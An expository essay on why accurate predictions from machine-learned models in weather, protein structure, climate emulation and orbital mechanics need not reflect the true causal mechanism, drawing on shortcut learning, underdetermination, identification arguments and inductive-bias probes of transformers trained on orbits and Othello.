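# Accurate Prediction Without the Right Mechanism in Scientific Machine Learning

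## What it means to predict well by the wrong mechanism

A model can predict a system accurately without representing the process that drives it. Planetary motion is the usual example. Early in the 17th century, the astronomer Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus. His geometry gave the planets' positions with great precision but did not explain them. Later in the century, Isaac Newton proposed a law of force, F = G m₁m₂/r², under which two bodies attract each other in proportion to the product of their masses, and the attraction weakens with the square of the distance between them. Kepler's ellipses follow from that law, as do answers to questions that the ellipses leave open.

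Suppose the sun's mass doubled overnight. Kepler's rules would still put the Earth on an ellipse, but they could not determine which one, because they don't include the sun's mass. Newton's law does, so we can use it to calculate the new orbit. If we treat the Earth's present orbit as a circle, the planet would be moving too slowly for the stronger pull. It would drop into a narrow ellipse that took it to a third of its present distance from the sun and back about every 141 days. The two accounts agree almost perfectly for the solar system as it stands, but they differ when something changes that was constant in the observations.

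The same question now applies to neural networks that forecast weather, predict the shapes of proteins and extend planetary orbits. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) uses the contrast to explain the "world model" that many people expect large networks to have. A world model is an internal representation of a system's state and of the rules by which it changes. It would capture both what happens next and why. Good predictions do not establish that a network has a world model, though they make it natural to expect one.

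### Mechanisms, shortcuts and interventions

The mechanism of a system is the causal process that generates the data, and it determines what would happen if part of the system were changed. A surrogate model, or emulator, learns from data to reproduce the output of a physical process or a computationally intensive simulation. It may or may not follow the mechanism. The direct way to find out is an intervention test, in which we deliberately change one input or condition and check whether the prediction changes as the mechanism requires.

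A surrogate has to learn from correlations in its data, and some of these are spurious, meaning that they would not hold if one of the two variables were changed alone. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and moonlight. The tidal range and the brightness of the night rise and fall together because both depend on the phase of the moon, but raising the tide by some other means would not brighten the night. A model that predicted tides from night-time brightness might still do fairly well, and a large part of the difficulty is that spurious correlations can be useful in this way. Bell and Wang also point out that models usually learn from a static snapshot of the world, in which nobody has intervened on anything. Developers of a surrogate for a simulation can intervene by changing a setting and running the simulation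 again.

A shortcut is a rule that gives right answers on the training and test data but does not follow the mechanism. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) built a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, with the stars always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons always in the other two. At least three rules solve this task: go by shape, count the white pixels (moons are smaller), or go by location. All three give the right answers on new pictures with the same arrangement, so testing on more of them cannot show which rule the network learned. When the researchers moved the shapes around, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had used location. This is a small example of underdetermination, where several mechanisms fit the available data equally well.

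Moving the stars is also an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data that a model learned from and the data on which people use it. Shifts can be much less visible. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a machine-learned forecasting system called AIFS, which starts each forecast from an "analysis", an estimate of the current weather produced by the centre's physics-based system. *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, reports that an upgrade to the physics-based system changed the analyses enough to raise the first version's errors in near-surface temperature by up to 20%, although the atmosphere itself had not changed. Further training on the new analyses restored the lost accuracy, except for a small loss in the Arctic. A failure like this shows how much a good score can depend on conditions that nobody listed, but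 it does not prove that a model uses a shortcut, since a model with sound physics can also do worse on unfamiliar input.

Such failures are much older than neural networks. In Berlin in 1904, a horse named Hans tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof, and many observers believed that he could count. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested him under varied conditions and reported the results in *Clever Hans*. With number cards, 98% of the horse's answers were right when the questioner knew the number and 8% when nobody present did. In tests with large blinders, Hans scored 89% when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. He was reacting to a slight upward jerk of the head that questioners made unconsciously when the taps reached the right number. Pfungst also tested this by intervention, and found that people could control the answers by making the movement deliberately. Image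 classifiers have relied on incidental cues too. Geirhos and colleagues recount that networks recognised cows on grass but not on a beach, and that a pneumonia detector from 2018 did badly on X-rays from unfamiliar hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token in the corner of the scan, and to base its prediction on that hospital's usual rate of pneumonia. In 2024 a team at Dartmouth Health deliberately demonstrated the problem with more than 25,000 knee X-rays. Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* describes how networks predicted from the images who drank beer or ate refried beans, using cues such as the make of the X-ray machine. When the team blocked one cue, the network picked up another.

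### How the three families of model work

A machine-learned weather model predicts the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead from its state at an earlier time. AIFS takes in two snapshots, one from six hours ago and one from now. Each gives temperature, humidity, wind and other quantities at the surface and at 13 pressure levels, on a grid with a spacing of about a quarter of a degree. The network predicts the snapshot six hours ahead, then uses that prediction as input for the next step. Forty steps make a ten-day forecast, which takes about two and a half minutes on one graphics processor. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes two stages of training. The network first learns single six-hour steps from the years 1979 to 2022 of ERA5, a reanalysis, or gridded record of past weather that combines observations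 with a physics-based model. It then trains on its own forecasts, up to 72 hours ahead, with more recent ECMWF analyses as the reference. *AIFS ENS becomes operational* (Lang and Magnusson) describes the same basic method for other systems, including GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. The equations of fluid motion helped to produce the training data, but the network does not solve them when it makes a forecast.

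A structure predictor turns a protein's sequence of amino acids into coordinates for its atoms. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) introduced AlphaFold 2, which also takes in an alignment of related sequences from other organisms. The alignment carries a good deal of information about shape, because two positions that tend to mutate together across species probably touch in the folded protein. The network keeps one table of sequences against positions and another of pairs of positions, and passes information between them through 48 blocks. It updates the pair table using triangles of positions, because the distances among three points have to be consistent. A last module starts with every amino acid at the same point, as a separate rigid piece, and shifts and turns the pieces into a structure. The whole network runs repeatedly,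 each time taking its previous output as an input. In the 2020 round of CASP, a blind contest on unpublished structures, AlphaFold 2's median backbone error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms), while the next best method's was 2.8.

AlphaFold 2 does not simulate a protein chain folding over time. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes it as an implicit mapping from sequence and evolutionary information to structure, with no compact theory of folding behind it. Its successor, AlphaFold 3, is a co-folding model, which predicts a protein together with the molecules bound to it. It starts with atoms at random positions and removes the noise step by step. ESMFold2, from the research organisation Biohub, predicts structures with the help of a language model trained on about 2.8 billion protein sequences. Biohub's core hypothesis is that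 such training makes a model internalise the rules of folding (Biohub, 2026). Accurate structures alone cannot confirm this hypothesis, because it is about mechanism.

A sequence model predicts an orbit much as a language model predicts a sentence. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used Newton's laws to simulate ten million solar systems and recorded the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 0.014 of the Earth–sun distance wide, and treated the bins as words. They then trained a transformer, the design behind most chatbots, with 109 million parameters. Given the positions so far, it assigns a probability to every candidate for the next one. Adding a likely candidate to those positions and running the network again extends the orbit. On solar systems outside the training data,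 the predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variance in position. However, the same network did badly when Vafa and colleagues trained it further to output Newton's forces.

### Four properties that come apart

A model can be right in at least four senses. It can have low error on held-out data, which is the same kind of data it was trained on but was not used in training. Its output can obey physical constraints. It can predict the effects of interventions correctly. And its internal computation can mirror the mechanism. Evidence for one of these is easily mistaken for evidence for the next.

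Rain forecasts can have low error without being physically consistent. The version of AIFS that ran before February 2025 made skilful forecasts, but it frequently predicted negative rainfall. In places it also predicted more convective rain (the part of the total that comes from rising warm air) than total rain. Protein models have had similar problems. The 2023 paper on *PoseBusters*, a suite of automatic checks for predicted positions of small molecules in proteins, reported that a method can score well on RMSD, the typical distance between predicted and measured atoms, while producing physically implausible arrangements. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, found that 4.4% of their model's predictions on the PoseBusters benchmark had the wrong chirality, meaning that part of a molecule was predicted as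 its mirror image. The model still clearly outscored the older docking programs on accuracy.

Developers can often repair such faults without teaching the model anything about the mechanism. Moldovan and colleagues added a final layer to AIFS that sets negative rain to zero. For convective rain, the layer squeezes the network's raw output into a fraction between 0 and 1 and multiplies it by the predicted total:

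convective rain = HardTanh(raw output) × total rain

The result can never exceed the total, whatever the rest of the network has learned about convection. Training with the layer did improve the rain forecasts. AlphaFold 2 has a comparable last step, in which a conventional force field corrects impossible bond geometry, but by Jumper and colleagues' measures this does not make the structure more accurate. Making a model more realistic also may not improve its scores. Clare and colleagues report that the second version of AIFS, which ECMWF's *Confirmation* notice dates to 12 May 2026, properly forms the Hadley circulation (the large loop of air that rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics), while the first version did not. This improvement did not translate directly into better verification scores, so those scores alone would have given little reason to choose the more realistic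 version.

A model's output can be physically reasonable and still be the wrong response to a change in the input. Cereblon is a protein that has an open shape on its own and a closed shape when certain drug-like molecules bind to it. Abramson and colleagues ran AlphaFold 3 on it with and without such a molecule, and got the closed shape both times. A benchmark made only of bound structures would count the closed shape as a success, because the error appears only when the model is run without the molecule. One protein is not enough evidence to judge how common this error is. Abramson and colleagues suggest that techniques for drawing more varied predictions from earlier AlphaFold models may help.

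A network can respond correctly to many changes in its input by using enough narrow rules, without a coherent model of the task. In the board game Othello, changing one earlier move changes which moves are legal now, and networks trained only on lists of moves nearly always propose a legal one. This does not establish that they keep track of the board. When Vafa and colleagues trained such networks further to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions often contained errors but still implied exactly the right set of legal moves. They also cite two studies that looked inside networks trained on Othello and on mathematical tasks, and found "bags of heuristics", or collections of narrow rules, rather than a coherent model of the task.

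This kind of mismatch is not always a fault. Physicists can compute an orbit from the principle of least action, which determines the whole path at once without calculating a force, and get the same answer as Newton's laws for any mass of the sun. The internal computation still matters because nobody can test every intervention, and it determines what a model will do in the untested cases.

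## Why a close fit to data can leave the mechanism undetermined

Several mechanisms can fit a data set equally well, even if the data set is error-free and arbitrarily large. This happens when inputs always vary together or when variables that matter are missing from the data. A learning system will still produce one rule, but something other than the data determines which one.

### Inputs that always move together

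In an invented example, a quantity y depends on two inputs, s and c, by the rule y = s + 0.5c. In every observation collected so far, s happens to be exactly three times c. Someone fits a model of the form y = as + bc to these observations.

Because s = 3c, the model predicts (3a + b)c. The true value is always 3.5c, so every pair of values for a and b with 3a + b = 3.5 fits with zero error. Testing on held-out observations cannot distinguish these pairs, because those observations have the same ratio of s to c. The pairs give different predictions only for combinations that never occurred in the data, such as s = 4 and c = 0.

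| Model (a, b) | Error on training and held-out data | Prediction at s = 4, c = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5), the true rule | 0 | 4 |
| (0, 3.5) | 0 | 0 |
| (−0.5, 5) | 0 | −2 |

All three models predict 0 when both inputs are 0. Raising s to 4 should therefore raise y by 4, but the middle model predicts no change and the last one predicts a decrease.

For any model in this family, the prediction error is exactly (a − 1)(s − 3c), where a − 1 is the error in the model's coefficient on s and s − 3c is how far the inputs depart from their usual ratio. If s stays within 0.01 of 3c, the model that ignores s is never wrong by more than 0.01, and a little measurement noise would hide that error. Climate emulators can face this problem when ocean temperature and carbon dioxide rise together in their training data.

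Data can identify a response only where the inputs vary. In *On uniqueness in structured model learning*, Morina and Holler (2024) prove a version of this for physical laws. They start from roughly correct equations and let a neural network learn the missing part. With complete and noiseless measurements, their method arrives at a unique answer, which reproduces the true dynamics for the states that appear in the data. For all other states, the answer depends on the regularisation, a penalty the modeller chooses to favour some functions over others.

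*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gives a more realistic case, in which outbreaks are simulated with a standard epidemic model that has two unknowns: the transmission rate β and the average duration D of an infection. Early on, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so the early data determine only that difference. A β of 0.3 per day with ten-day infections and a β of 0.7 per day with two-day infections both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day. But at the peak, about 30% of the population is infectious in the first epidemic and less than 5% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues found pairs of values that fitted the early data identically but predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart, even though the form of their model was exactly right.

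The same data can also fit equations of different forms. *Symbolic Recovery of Differential Equations* (2022) gives the example of a soliton, a single wave that keeps its shape as it travels at a constant speed c. It solves the Korteweg–De Vries equation, which describes waves in shallow water. It also solves the much simpler equation uₜ = −c uₓ, as does any fixed shape moving at speed c. A recording of one soliton therefore can't show which equation is right. Recording both a tall soliton and a short one could, because taller solitons travel faster under the Korteweg–De Vries equation, while all waves travel at the same speed under the simpler one.

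*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) recounts a general theorem behind these cases. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that for almost all causal models, observational data leave the effects of interventions undetermined. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (2021) reports that for almost any causal system, there is a neural model that matches all the observational data but responds to interventions differently from the system.

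### Variables missing from the data

Falasca (2026), in *Probing forced responses and causality in data-driven climate emulators*, studied what hidden variables do to an emulator, using a system small enough to check completely. The test relies on the impulse response operator, which records how a system reacts to a small nudge. To measure it, we start the system from many different states and run each one twice, once with a small nudge to the variable xⱼ and once without. The operator is the difference between the two averages at a later time t, divided by the size of the nudge:

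Rₖⱼ(t) = [⟨A(xₖ(t))⟩ with nudge − ⟨A(xₖ(t))⟩ without nudge] / δxⱼ(0), as δxⱼ(0) → 0

Here A is whatever we want to follow. Falasca used the value of xₖ, which gives the change in the mean, and its squared distance from the mean, which gives the change in the variance. The operator matters because a sustained push amounts to a long series of nudges, and for small pushes their effects add up. If fⱼ is the push on variable j, the total response is

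δ⟨A(xₖ(t))⟩ = Σⱼ ∫₀ᵗ Rₖⱼ(τ) fⱼ(t − τ) dτ

An emulator with the right operator will therefore respond correctly to any small push, including ones that nobody has tried.

The system itself is a "triad" of three variables, which imitates the structure of the equations in large climate models:

dx₁ = (L₁₁x₁ + L₁₂x₂ + L₁₃x₃ + I x₁x₂) dt

dx₂ = (−L₁₂x₁ − I x₁² − (γ₂/ε) x₂) dt + (σ₂/√ε) dW₂

dx₃ = (−L₁₃x₁ − (γ₃/ε) x₃) dt + (σ₃/√ε) dW₃

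The L terms link the variables linearly, I sets the strength of the nonlinear link, the γ terms add damping, and dW₂ and dW₃ add random noise. A small ε makes x₂ and x₃ change much faster than x₁.

Falasca first set ε to 1 and gave a neural emulator all three variables over ten million time steps. The emulator reproduced the ordinary statistics, such as how often each value occurs and how quickly the variables lose their correlation with their own past. It also reproduced how the mean responds to a small push and, fairly closely, how the variance responds. It also did well under a slowly growing push to x₁. A linear emulator matched most of the ordinary statistics too, but its variance did not respond to any push, because pushing a linear system with constant noise shifts the whole distribution without changing its width.

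The neural emulator learned the effects of interventions from data in which nobody had intervened. It could do this because the random kicks kept moving the three variables into new combinations, so the data already contained something like the nudges. The fluctuation–dissipation theorem from physics relates such fluctuations to the system's response to a small nudge. When the variables have a roughly Gaussian distribution, it reduces to R(t) = C(t)C(0)⁻¹, where R(t) is the average response a time t after the nudge, and C(t) holds the covariances between the variables at one moment and a time t later. If one variable were always three times another, C(0) would have no inverse and the formula would fail, as the fit did in the invented example.

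Falasca then set ε to 0.01 and gave the emulator only x₁. When random noise of constant size represented the hidden variables, the emulator got the distribution of x₁ wrong, its mean response faded too slowly, and it missed the variance response. Much of this error arises because the hidden x₂ enters the first equation of the triad as (L₁₂ + I x₁)x₂, so the size of its effect on x₁ depends on x₁ itself. When Falasca let the noise vary with x₁, the distribution was much better and the variance response was roughly right, but both responses still faded too slowly. The two emulators had nearly the same mean response, so comparing only the mean responses would not have distinguished them.

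The slow fading was a sign of memory: the hidden variables depend on earlier values of x₁, so its present value is not enough to predict what comes next. Falasca averaged the data over ten time steps before training. This is a form of coarse-graining (removing small scales, fast changes or some variables from data), which weather emulators also do when they work in six-hour steps. The emulator with varying noise then matched the distribution and the peak of the variance response, though the response decayed at a slightly wrong rate. However, Falasca had to choose the variable, the form of the noise and the averaging, and modelling one of the fast variables alone would not have worked.

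Falasca presents the triad as an analogy for climate emulators, and excludes short-range weather forecasting, where responses to outside forcing matter less. Falasca also had success in a more realistic case, training a small emulator on 600 years of a climate model with constant carbon dioxide, using 20 patterns of sea surface temperature and the planet's overall radiation balance. The emulator was then given sea surface temperatures from a run in which carbon dioxide rose by 1% a year. With the gas's direct effect removed, it produced a radiation trend of −0.034 watts per square metre per year, compared with −0.043 in the climate model. It also reproduced a known causal pattern, in which warming in the eastern tropical Pacific amplifies global warming and warming in the western Pacific dampens it. The emulator's variance responses changed from one training run to the next, so Falasca did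 not report them.

### How a learning system settles on one rule

When several rules fit the data equally well, the one a system learns depends on its inductive bias, meaning the kind of rule it tends to settle on. Every system needs such a bias. In 1996, David Wolpert proved a "no free lunch" theorem about problems where each case has one of two labels. Averaged over every possible labelling of the cases, every learning method gets exactly 50% of the unseen cases right, because half of the labellings that agree with the training data give an unseen case one label and half give it the other.

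Learning can still work despite the no free lunch theorem, because the theorem averages over all possible labellings of the data, and almost all of these have no pattern. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) point out in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that at most about one in a million could be produced by a computer program at least 21 bits shorter than the labelling. Real data are far more compressible, and neural networks seem to favour simple patterns too. The language model GPT-3 favoured number sequences that came from simple rules, and so did untrained networks with random weights. This is a good reason to expect networks to do better than chance on new cases, but the simplest rule need not be the true mechanism.

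The invented example shows how an inductive bias picks one solution among many. Networks usually learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error. Since s is always three times c, each step changes a by three times as much as b, so a − 3b stays constant during training. If both start at zero, training ends at a = 1.05 and b = 0.35, the solution with the smallest a² + b². It predicts 4.2 at the test point, which is close to the true 4 only by luck, because the prediction depends on the units of c. If we record c in units a tenth of the size, every value of c is ten times larger. The system is the same and the procedure still fits the data perfectly, but training now ends, in the original units, at about a = 0.10 and b = 3.2, and the prediction is about 0.4.

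Statisticians have known for decades that many models can be equally accurate. Breiman (2001) named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five of 30 variables for an equation, and many of the resulting equations may come within 1% of the lowest error even though they use different variables. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

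D'Amour and colleagues showed that this has practical effects in larger systems. They built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure from genetic data. Many genetic variants are so closely correlated that one can stand in for another, and each predictor used a different selection of stand-ins. The predictors did about equally well on the British population that supplied the training data, but their accuracy varied much more on a "non-British" group. The rank correlation between accuracy on the two groups was only 0.135, so a predictor's accuracy on the British group gave almost no indication of its accuracy on the other. D'Amour and colleagues also trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed. All of them had an accuracy of about 75.9% on ordinary test images, but they behaved differently under distribution shift. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) compared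 sets of 50 models, including some for breast ultrasound, and found that choosing the one with the best validation score was arbitrary.

### The argument from identification

McCormick (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, turns these observations into a general argument against reading mechanisms off good predictions. It has five premises:

1. Scientists rarely observe the drivers of a process directly. They observe proxies, such as the colour of a pea instead of its genes.
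2. Different combinations of drivers and measurement processes can produce exactly the same proxies, with or without measurement noise.
3. The data answer a question about the mechanism only if every mechanism compatible with them, and with the stated assumptions, gives the same answer.
4. When there are many variables, the data usually fill only a thin part of the space of possible inputs. Mechanisms can agree there and disagree everywhere else.
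5. More data of the same kind cannot separate mechanisms that produce identical data.

McCormick concludes that accurate prediction is not enough to show that a model has the right mechanism. Researchers also need "identifying structure", which consists of stated limits on the possible mechanisms and measurement processes, and data that would differ under rival mechanisms.

The proof about thin data starts with any function that fits and adds a smooth bump in a region that contains no data. The new function fits exactly as well but gives different answers in that region. McCormick also ran a simulation with 20 inputs, one of which was nearly a copy of another. Twenty-two models of three types had almost the same small error on held-out data, but their predictions diverged when McCormick changed only the near-copy.

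More data cannot settle a question when two mechanisms produce identical data but imply different answers to it. A procedure that uses only the data gives each answer with the same probability under both mechanisms. Those two probabilities add up to at most 1, so under at least one of the mechanisms the procedure is wrong at least half the time, however many observations it has.

These proofs are sound and show that rival mechanisms exist, but they don't show that trained networks usually learn the wrong one. A function with a pointless bump fits the data, but a network with a sensible inductive bias may almost never produce it. Some of the ambiguity is also harmless. In McCormick's example, we could replace a hidden driver S with log S if we made a compensating change to our account of how the instrument works. The choice matters if we want to know whether the driver's effect is linear,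 but not if both versions answer our question in the same way. McCormick accepts that the mechanisms are equivalent for such a question.

The premise about proxies fits scientific emulators least well, because a developer who trains on a simulation can often record its full state. Falasca's first experiment shows how much a network can then learn from varied data. The argument is stronger for observational data, where the important variables may be unknown. In both settings, the argument is a reason not to infer a mechanism from a close fit, but it doesn't show that the mechanism is absent.

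### When the ambiguity goes away

More varied data can be enough to identify the right rule without any experiment. In the invented example, suppose a second set of observations has s equal to twice c. The fit now has to satisfy 2a + b = 2.5 as well as 3a + b = 3.5, and the only solution is the true rule. More observations with the old ratio would not have ruled out the other solutions. *Recovering Governing Equations from Solution Data* (2026) works out when several observed solutions are enough to determine the differential equation behind them.

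McCormick illustrates the value of variety with Gregor Mendel's peas. When Mendel crossed hybrid plants with each other, the offspring were round and yellow, round and green, wrinkled and yellow, or wrinkled and green in the ratio 9:3:3:1. Two weighted coin flips per seed would give the same ratio if they gave each seed a 3/4 chance of being round and an independent 3/4 chance of being yellow, whatever its parents were. Crossing a hybrid with a wrinkled green plant distinguishes the two explanations. Mendel's rules give a quarter of each type, while the coin flips still give 9/16 round and yellow.

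McCormick trained 60 small networks only on simulated offspring of the hybrids, then had them predict the result of the cross with the wrinkled green plant. The most accurate networks gave different predictions, and on average they put nearly half the probability on round yellow offspring. After the networks were trained on several labelled types of cross, their average prediction was between 24% and 26% for each type of offspring, and the disagreement between them fell by about two-thirds. But the new training data included the cross being tested, so the result shows that the right data can settle a question, not that the networks learned the rules of inheritance.

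Interventions deliberately vary the conditions under which data are collected, but they help identify a mechanism only if the rival mechanisms predict different results. Scientists therefore have to choose each experiment with a hypothesis in mind. *Unsatz* (2026), a benchmark for automated scientific discovery, describes a scientist who can measure two populations of organisms that may compete directly or only through a shared resource. Adding a pulse of one population helps to separate these possibilities, and a long run can reveal slow depletion of the resource. McCormick's history of the miasma theory, which blamed disease on bad air, describes an intervention that did not separate the rival theories. Foul smells did predict disease, and cleaning up filth often improved health. But filth also carried germs, so both the miasma theory and the germ theory could explain why the clean-ups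 worked. Comparing people with different water supplies was more informative because it separated exposure to contaminated water from exposure to bad air.

Simplicity is a weaker remedy. Preferring models with fewer variables leaves two candidates in the invented example, y = 3.5c and y = 1.17s, and rules out the true model. Preferring short equations would lead us to the wrong law for the soliton in shallow water. McCormick argues that simplicity is itself an assumption about the mechanism, and that people who rely on it should state which kind of simplicity they mean and what evidence would count against their choice.

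Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, makes a better case for simple models on practical grounds. When many models are about equally accurate, some of them are likely to be simple. When Rudin's team predicted manhole fires in New York from very noisy records, complex methods did no better than a basic statistical model that engineers could understand and correct. But the same abundance of good models makes it hard to know whether a simple one is true, and Rudin recommends separate methods for causal questions. Rudin also expects the effect to be weaker when the data have little noise. That may be right for many problems, but when inputs are correlated, several models can fit equally well even without noise, as in the invented example.

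Knowledge from outside the data can help identify the right mechanism when choosing the simplest model cannot. In the epidemic example, studies of patients can establish how long infections last, and modelers can then calculate the transmission rate from the growth rate. *The Causal-Neural Connection* finds that building a known causal diagram into a neural network can, under some conditions, make its predictions about interventions match the true system. McCormick counts AlphaFold 2 as a success of this kind because it combined a flexible network with evolutionary and geometric knowledge to answer a narrow question.

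## Planetary orbits: testing models where the true law is known

Planetary orbits make a good test case because we know the law behind them and can simulate as many solar systems as we like. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer only on planets' positions and concluded from their tests that it had not learned anything like Newton's law of gravity. A group at Stanford has since argued that this result depends on how the positions are given to the network and how far back its input goes.

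### An accurate model of orbits

Each of the ten million simulated systems had up to ten planets orbiting one star, whose mass was between half and five times the sun's. The simulation left out the planets' small pull on each other, so every orbit was an exact ellipse. Half of the sequences recorded positions every week and half every six months, with a marker at the start to indicate which. The data totaled 20 billion tokens, the units that a transformer reads one at a time. Almost all of these tokens were binned coordinates.

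The network learned this task very well. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that repeated the last position, and a hundred steps ahead it was still about 1,000 times smaller. But since the orbits were ellipses, a network could in principle make these predictions using Kepler's laws, without representing force.

### The inductive bias probe

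Vafa and colleagues therefore tested how the network generalises from a few examples of a new task. Their method, the inductive bias probe, uses fine-tuning, which means briefly training a network on a second task after it has learned a first. If the first round of training led the network to organise its inputs by physical state, and the new task is to predict a quantity that depends only on that state, then the network's predictions for unseen cases should also depend only on the state.

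The method is easiest to follow on the simplest system they studied, a "lattice" of two to five positions in a row. The network reads a list of moves (left, right or stay) that starts from position 1. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* compares this to a frog that jumps between lily pads and calls out what it is doing. The moves "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end at position 2, so they lead to the same state. The probe then works as follows:

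1. The researchers give each position a random label, 0 or 1.
2. They fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 lists of moves, each with the label of the position where it ends.
3. The copy predicts labels for other lists.
4. They repeat this with 100 small data sets, drawing new labels each time.
5. They compare the predictions for pairs of lists.

Write φ(x) for the state that a list x leads to, and m_D(x) for the prediction after fine-tuning on data set D. The probe gives two scores, one for respecting state (R-IB) and one for distinguishing state (D-IB):

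R-IB = P[ m_D(xᵢ) = m_D(xⱼ), given φ(xᵢ) = φ(xⱼ) ]

D-IB = 1 − P[ m_D(xᵢ) = m_D(xⱼ), given φ(xᵢ) ≠ φ(xⱼ) ]

R-IB is high if lists that end in the same state get the same prediction. D-IB is high if lists that end in different states tend to get different predictions. Both scores are necessary, because a network that always output 1 would have a perfect R-IB without distinguishing between any states. Two different positions share a random label half the time, so Vafa and colleagues rescaled the scores to make 1 perfect and 0 uninformative.

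The state of a planet is continuous: it consists of the masses, the relative position and the relative velocity. For orbits, the new quantities were random linear functions of these numbers, and the researchers measured how similar two predictions were across the 100 fine-tuned copies:

I(xᵢ, xⱼ) = −E_D[ (m_D(xᵢ) − m_D(xⱼ))² ]

They compared the result with an "oracle", a simple model that was given the true state. If the network had extrapolated from the Newtonian state, it and the oracle would have treated the same pairs of orbits as similar. Instead, the network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

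### Five formulas for one force

In the second test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network to predict the force on the eight planets of our solar system, giving it the correct force at 1% of the points. Its predictions for the remaining points were poor. An oracle that looked up the two most similar labelled states did well, so the labels contained enough information for good predictions.

They then fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in a larger set of 10,000 systems. They looked for a law in its predictions with symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran the search on five samples of 1,000 predictions each, and called each sample a galaxy.

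| Predictions searched | Formula found for the force |
|---|---|
| Oracle, all five samples | m₁m₂ / r² (the true law) |
| Transformer, sample 1 | [sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| Transformer, sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Transformer, sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| Transformer, sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Transformer, sample 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

The transformer's formulas make no physical sense, and three of them don't even contain the distance r. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample. A safer conclusion is that its predictions follow no short law. The five samples were drawn at random from the same test set, and one fine-tuned network made all the predictions. The search returns the best formula it finds even when no simple formula fits, and that formula can easily change with the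 sample.

The comparison is also flawed because the oracle received the planet's mass directly, while the positions contained almost no information about it. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but that mass cancels when we calculate the acceleration: a = F/m = GM/r², where M is the mass of the star. A heavy planet and a light one can therefore follow the same orbit.

Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem in two ways. They included two correct forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data, which is enough in principle because only r changes along an orbit. They also trained a new transformer on ten million pairs of bodies with comparable masses. Both bodies in such a pair visibly circle their common centre, so one can infer both masses from their motion. The probe results were nearly identical, and the search returned F ∝ m₁/eʳ. This formula correctly grows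 with one mass and shrinks with distance, but it is still wrong. Missing information about mass therefore can't explain the whole failure.

A smaller experiment tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three large language models from 2025. Each received 450 positions from a simulated orbit and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the rest without being told that the numbers were forces. Most of the answers were poor. The test covered only five solar systems, and much stronger models have since replaced all three, so it is mainly of historical interest.

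### Boards with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues applied the probe to five types of network on the lattice and on Othello, where the state is the whole board. For Othello they used openings made from one set of moves in different orders, so that a network could not score well just by recognising which moves had occurred. Before fine-tuning, each network's top choice was a legal move at least 99% of the time in both settings. The transformer's probe scores were much less impressive:

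| Transformer | Lattice, R-IB | Lattice, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without earlier training | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Trained to predict moves | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

Training on moves helped the transformer respect state on the five-position lattice. In Othello, it did not help with this and made the network worse at telling boards apart. All the networks scored well on lattices with very few positions and worse as the number grew. The transformer did consistently worse than the other types of network, which process a sequence by updating a running summary. One of these, an LSTM, scored 0.78 and 0.92 on the five-position lattice.

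One explanation is that the networks group states by which moves are legal next. On the five-position lattice, positions 2, 3 and 4 all allow the same three moves, so a network can predict the legal next moves without distinguishing these positions. To test this explanation, Vafa and colleagues calculated D-IB separately for pairs of different states with the same legal moves and for pairs whose legal moves differ. The Othello transformer scored 0.46 on the first group and 0.63 on the second. Every type of network scored higher on the second group in both settings.

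Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, traced this pattern to the training signal. Some squares on an Othello board don't affect which moves are legal next. The researchers found that predicting the next move gave the network no detectable push to represent these squares, but two other effects did. Predictions of later moves can draw on what the network computed earlier, and the network uses the same parameters at every point in the game, so a skill that helps at one point carries over to others. The network therefore learned the seemingly useless squares, but less robustly than the others.

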